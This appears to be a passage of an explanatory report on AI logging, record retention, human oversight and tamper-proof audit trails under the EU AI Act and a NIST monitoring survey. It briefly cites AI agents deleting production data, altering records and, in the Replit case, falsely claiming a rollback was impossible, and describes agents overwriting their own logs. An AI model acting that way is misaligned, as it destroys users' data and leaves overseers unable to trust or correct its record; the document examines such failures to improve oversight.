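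When it takes effect, providers will have to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data, some of which may come from deployers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. They will also need a written monitoring plan. The European Commission was originally supposed to issue a binding template for this plan, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission now has to publish only guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027.

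### Whether six months is long enough

Providers must keep logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Many disputes last longer than six months. Nick van Terheyden won his case against Cigna seven months after his blood test. The part-time worker in Michigan took a year and a half to overturn her fraud finding, and by the end of the state's review in August 2017 some findings were almost four years old. An organisation that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to replay in any of these cases. Keeping logs until the appeal period and any open dispute have ended would be more sensible.

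Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's own control. After the PocketOS deletion, Cursor would have had the record of the agent's decision, and Railway would have had the record of the token's permissions. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A careful provider could use that agreement to obtain the model version and server group that produced each answer, though the article does not mention either.

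Unlike reports under the Digital Services Act, these logs are not public. The EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to preserve data for an investigation, but this can't recover logs they have already deleted.

### What the required logs would identify

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. An investigator who needed four basic facts about a failure would find this in the text:

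| Fact | Most high-risk systems | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt version | Not named | Not named |
| Data read | Not named | The reference database, and the input that produced a match |
| Credential used | Not named | Not named |
| Reviewer's time | Not named | Who verified the result, but not how long they took |

Even for biometric systems, the log records when each use of the system starts and ends. These times would show how long a review took only if the person checked the match during that period and did nothing else.

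A regulator could still argue that the three purposes imply some of these fields. A new system prompt can change a system's behaviour as much as a new model, so a provider that doesn't log prompt versions may be unable to spot a substantial modification. A token with too many permissions is also a risk, as the PocketOS incident showed. But a provider could reply that inputs, outputs and times give enough traceability for its product, and nothing in the text clearly contradicts that.

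*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for workflows shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The paper describes well what investigators need, but its reading of the law is less convincing. The legislators required reviewers' names to be recorded for biometric systems, and could have required the same for every high-risk system but did not.

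Standards and guidance may fill the gap. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 12, 14 and 26, and European standards bodies are working on technical standards. Following these standards is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to comply with the legal requirements they cover. Engineers have also suggested what to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each time the model produces an output, with identifiers for the datasets and a unique number for each run that produces a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the effect of an action, with an entry for every handoff between agents. Either proposal would help with diagnosis, but the law does not require companies to follow them.

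### Awareness of over-reliance

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

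A reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve the fiftieth prompt without checking it. The wording on support is more useful, because a reviewer with 400 cases a day arguably lacks that support. Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it sets no error-detection rate, review time or maximum caseload.

This makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods can't easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can check that the stop button works and that staff attended a course. To test whether oversight is effective, the inspector would need to do something like plant errors and decide what share of them reviewers should catch.

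The strictest rule again concerns remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The log has to identify both people. It would need to record more than that to show that the checks were separate, since the second person may have seen the first one's approval and agreed with it.

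### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one for the wider community of both groups (157). These figures add up to 216, but the document gives a total of over 250. Staff also reviewed 87 papers published up to June 2025, so the review predates most of the experiments on finding the failing step in an agent's trace.

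Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements into six categories of monitoring, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The table pairs each category with an example from the cases already described.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Claude Code's lower scores with the length limit in its prompt |
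| Operations | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | Claude requests sent to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | The share of planted commands that testers caught |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | A powerful token in a file that agents and intruders could read |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether YouTube's reports match the EU's database |
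| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Wages and tax refunds taken from thousands of people in Michigan |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Failure attribution benchmarks fit that interpretation, since they almost entirely omit human review. But the counts show only what attendees chose to talk about, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs.

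Fragmented logging is one of the most relevant barriers to diagnosis. When a system runs on many machines, its logs are hard to collect in one place, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. In the automated refund process described earlier, the warning that revealed the cause came a third of a second before the error. If the two agents had run on servers whose clocks differed by half a second, sorting the entries by time could have put the error before the warning. Parent-child links between the steps avoid this problem because they don't depend on the clocks.

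The other major barrier is the lack of ground truth, the reliable answers against which outputs can be checked. Rao and colleagues cite research that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Re-checking a random sample of outputs helps if an expert can work out the right answer, as with a refund. It helps less with a hiring tool, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so a second review of the application can show only whether an expert agrees with the tool.

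Companies that lack labels often look for drift, a change in the data the system receives. But drift and a rise in errors can each occur without the other. When the clothing shop shortened its refund period, the right answer to customers' questions changed, but the questions might have looked exactly as before, in which case a drift alarm would not have gone off.

Attendees also wanted baselines for normal performance, thresholds that trigger a review, and a plan for handling anomalies. One complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". The survey doesn't resolve these complaints. NIST's *New Report* describes the main contribution of NIST AI 800-4 as identifying and organising the challenges, so the document sets no requirements for companies to meet.

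### The costs of keeping more

Storage is probably the smallest cost of keeping text logs. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and each trace takes up one megabyte, about the size of the long logs in the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8. Six months of traces would fill about 18 terabytes, which would cost roughly $360 a month to store at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Reading the traces costs far more, since a person who spent 20 minutes on each would need 133 hours to examine 400 of them.

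Privacy is a more serious objection to logging. Traces can contain medical details, salaries and confidential code, and the AI Act leaves data protection law in force. Removing names may not protect users' privacy, because the times and details of an agent's actions can identify them. Some companies also can't share logs with an outside investigator without their customers' consent.

Records of human review create a similar problem for employees, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. A manager could use review times to punish the slowest reviewer, who may be the most careful. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but that notice concerns the AI system and may not explain how the employer will use review times. The Act also classes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, so a tool that scores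 reviewers from their logs could also need logging and oversight.

Organisations usually respond with redaction, access limits, sampling and retention limits, each of which makes some investigations harder.

Redaction removes or masks personal details. Replacing a customer's name with the same code every time lets an investigator link her calls without knowing who she is. But investigators may need the removed text for a replay. Automatic redaction also misses some sensitive material. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which detectors of personal information mostly failed to flag sensitive sexual content.

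Access limits keep the full text but restrict who can read it, for example by requiring engineers to give a reason before they open a conversation. The system should also record who opens the logs. These limits can slow debugging, as Anthropic's privacy limits did in 2025. For review times, a company could show managers only team averages and reserve individual records for investigating a particular error.

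Sampling means keeping the full trace of only some tasks. If a company handles 100,000 tasks a day, a random 1% is enough to estimate an error rate, but it has only a 1% chance of including the task a particular customer complains about. Also keeping every trace that contains an error message would help, but many failures don't produce one. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems may not be allowed to discard the other traces, since Articles 19 and 26 require them to keep the logs their systems generate. They can still have people read only a sample of the traces.

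Deleting data after a set period reduces the harm from a leak. Where the law allows it, a company can delete conversations sooner than records of versions, permissions and times. It can also suspend deletion for any case under dispute. Using one short period for all data is simpler, but it favours the organisation over anyone who discovers a wrong decision late.

### Keeping the audit trail out of the system's reach

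An audit trail is of little use if the system it covers can change it. An agent with broad permissions might delete or overwrite its logs, either deliberately or by accident while clearing disk space or repairing something else. In OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents altered records. Article 12 contains no rule against tampering with logs, although the Act has separate cybersecurity requirements.

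The basic protection is to store the trail under a different account, on a service where the agent's credentials let it add entries but not edit or delete them. Administrators of the AI system shouldn't be able to edit or delete entries either, because an organisation may want to hide its own mistakes.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. Each entry *e* gets a fingerprint *h* that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

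*h*₅ = H(*e*₅, *h*₄)

If someone changes entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, or delete the last entries without breaking the chain. The company therefore needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as an auditor.

A permanent record seems to conflict with the duty to delete personal data. One solution is to store the personal text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The company calculates the fingerprint from the text and a secret random value, so that nobody can guess a short text by trying likely candidates. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the text and the random value, and can still verify the rest of the chain.

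None of this ensures that an entry is accurate. If an agent writes its own log, a hash chain will preserve its mistakes and fabrications, such as the Replit agent's statement that a rollback was impossible. The entry for a tool call should therefore come from the software that carried out the call. Comparing that entry with the agent's trace can also reveal missing entries. For example, if Railway's log contains a deletion that Cursor's trace lacks, one of the records is incomplete or wrong.
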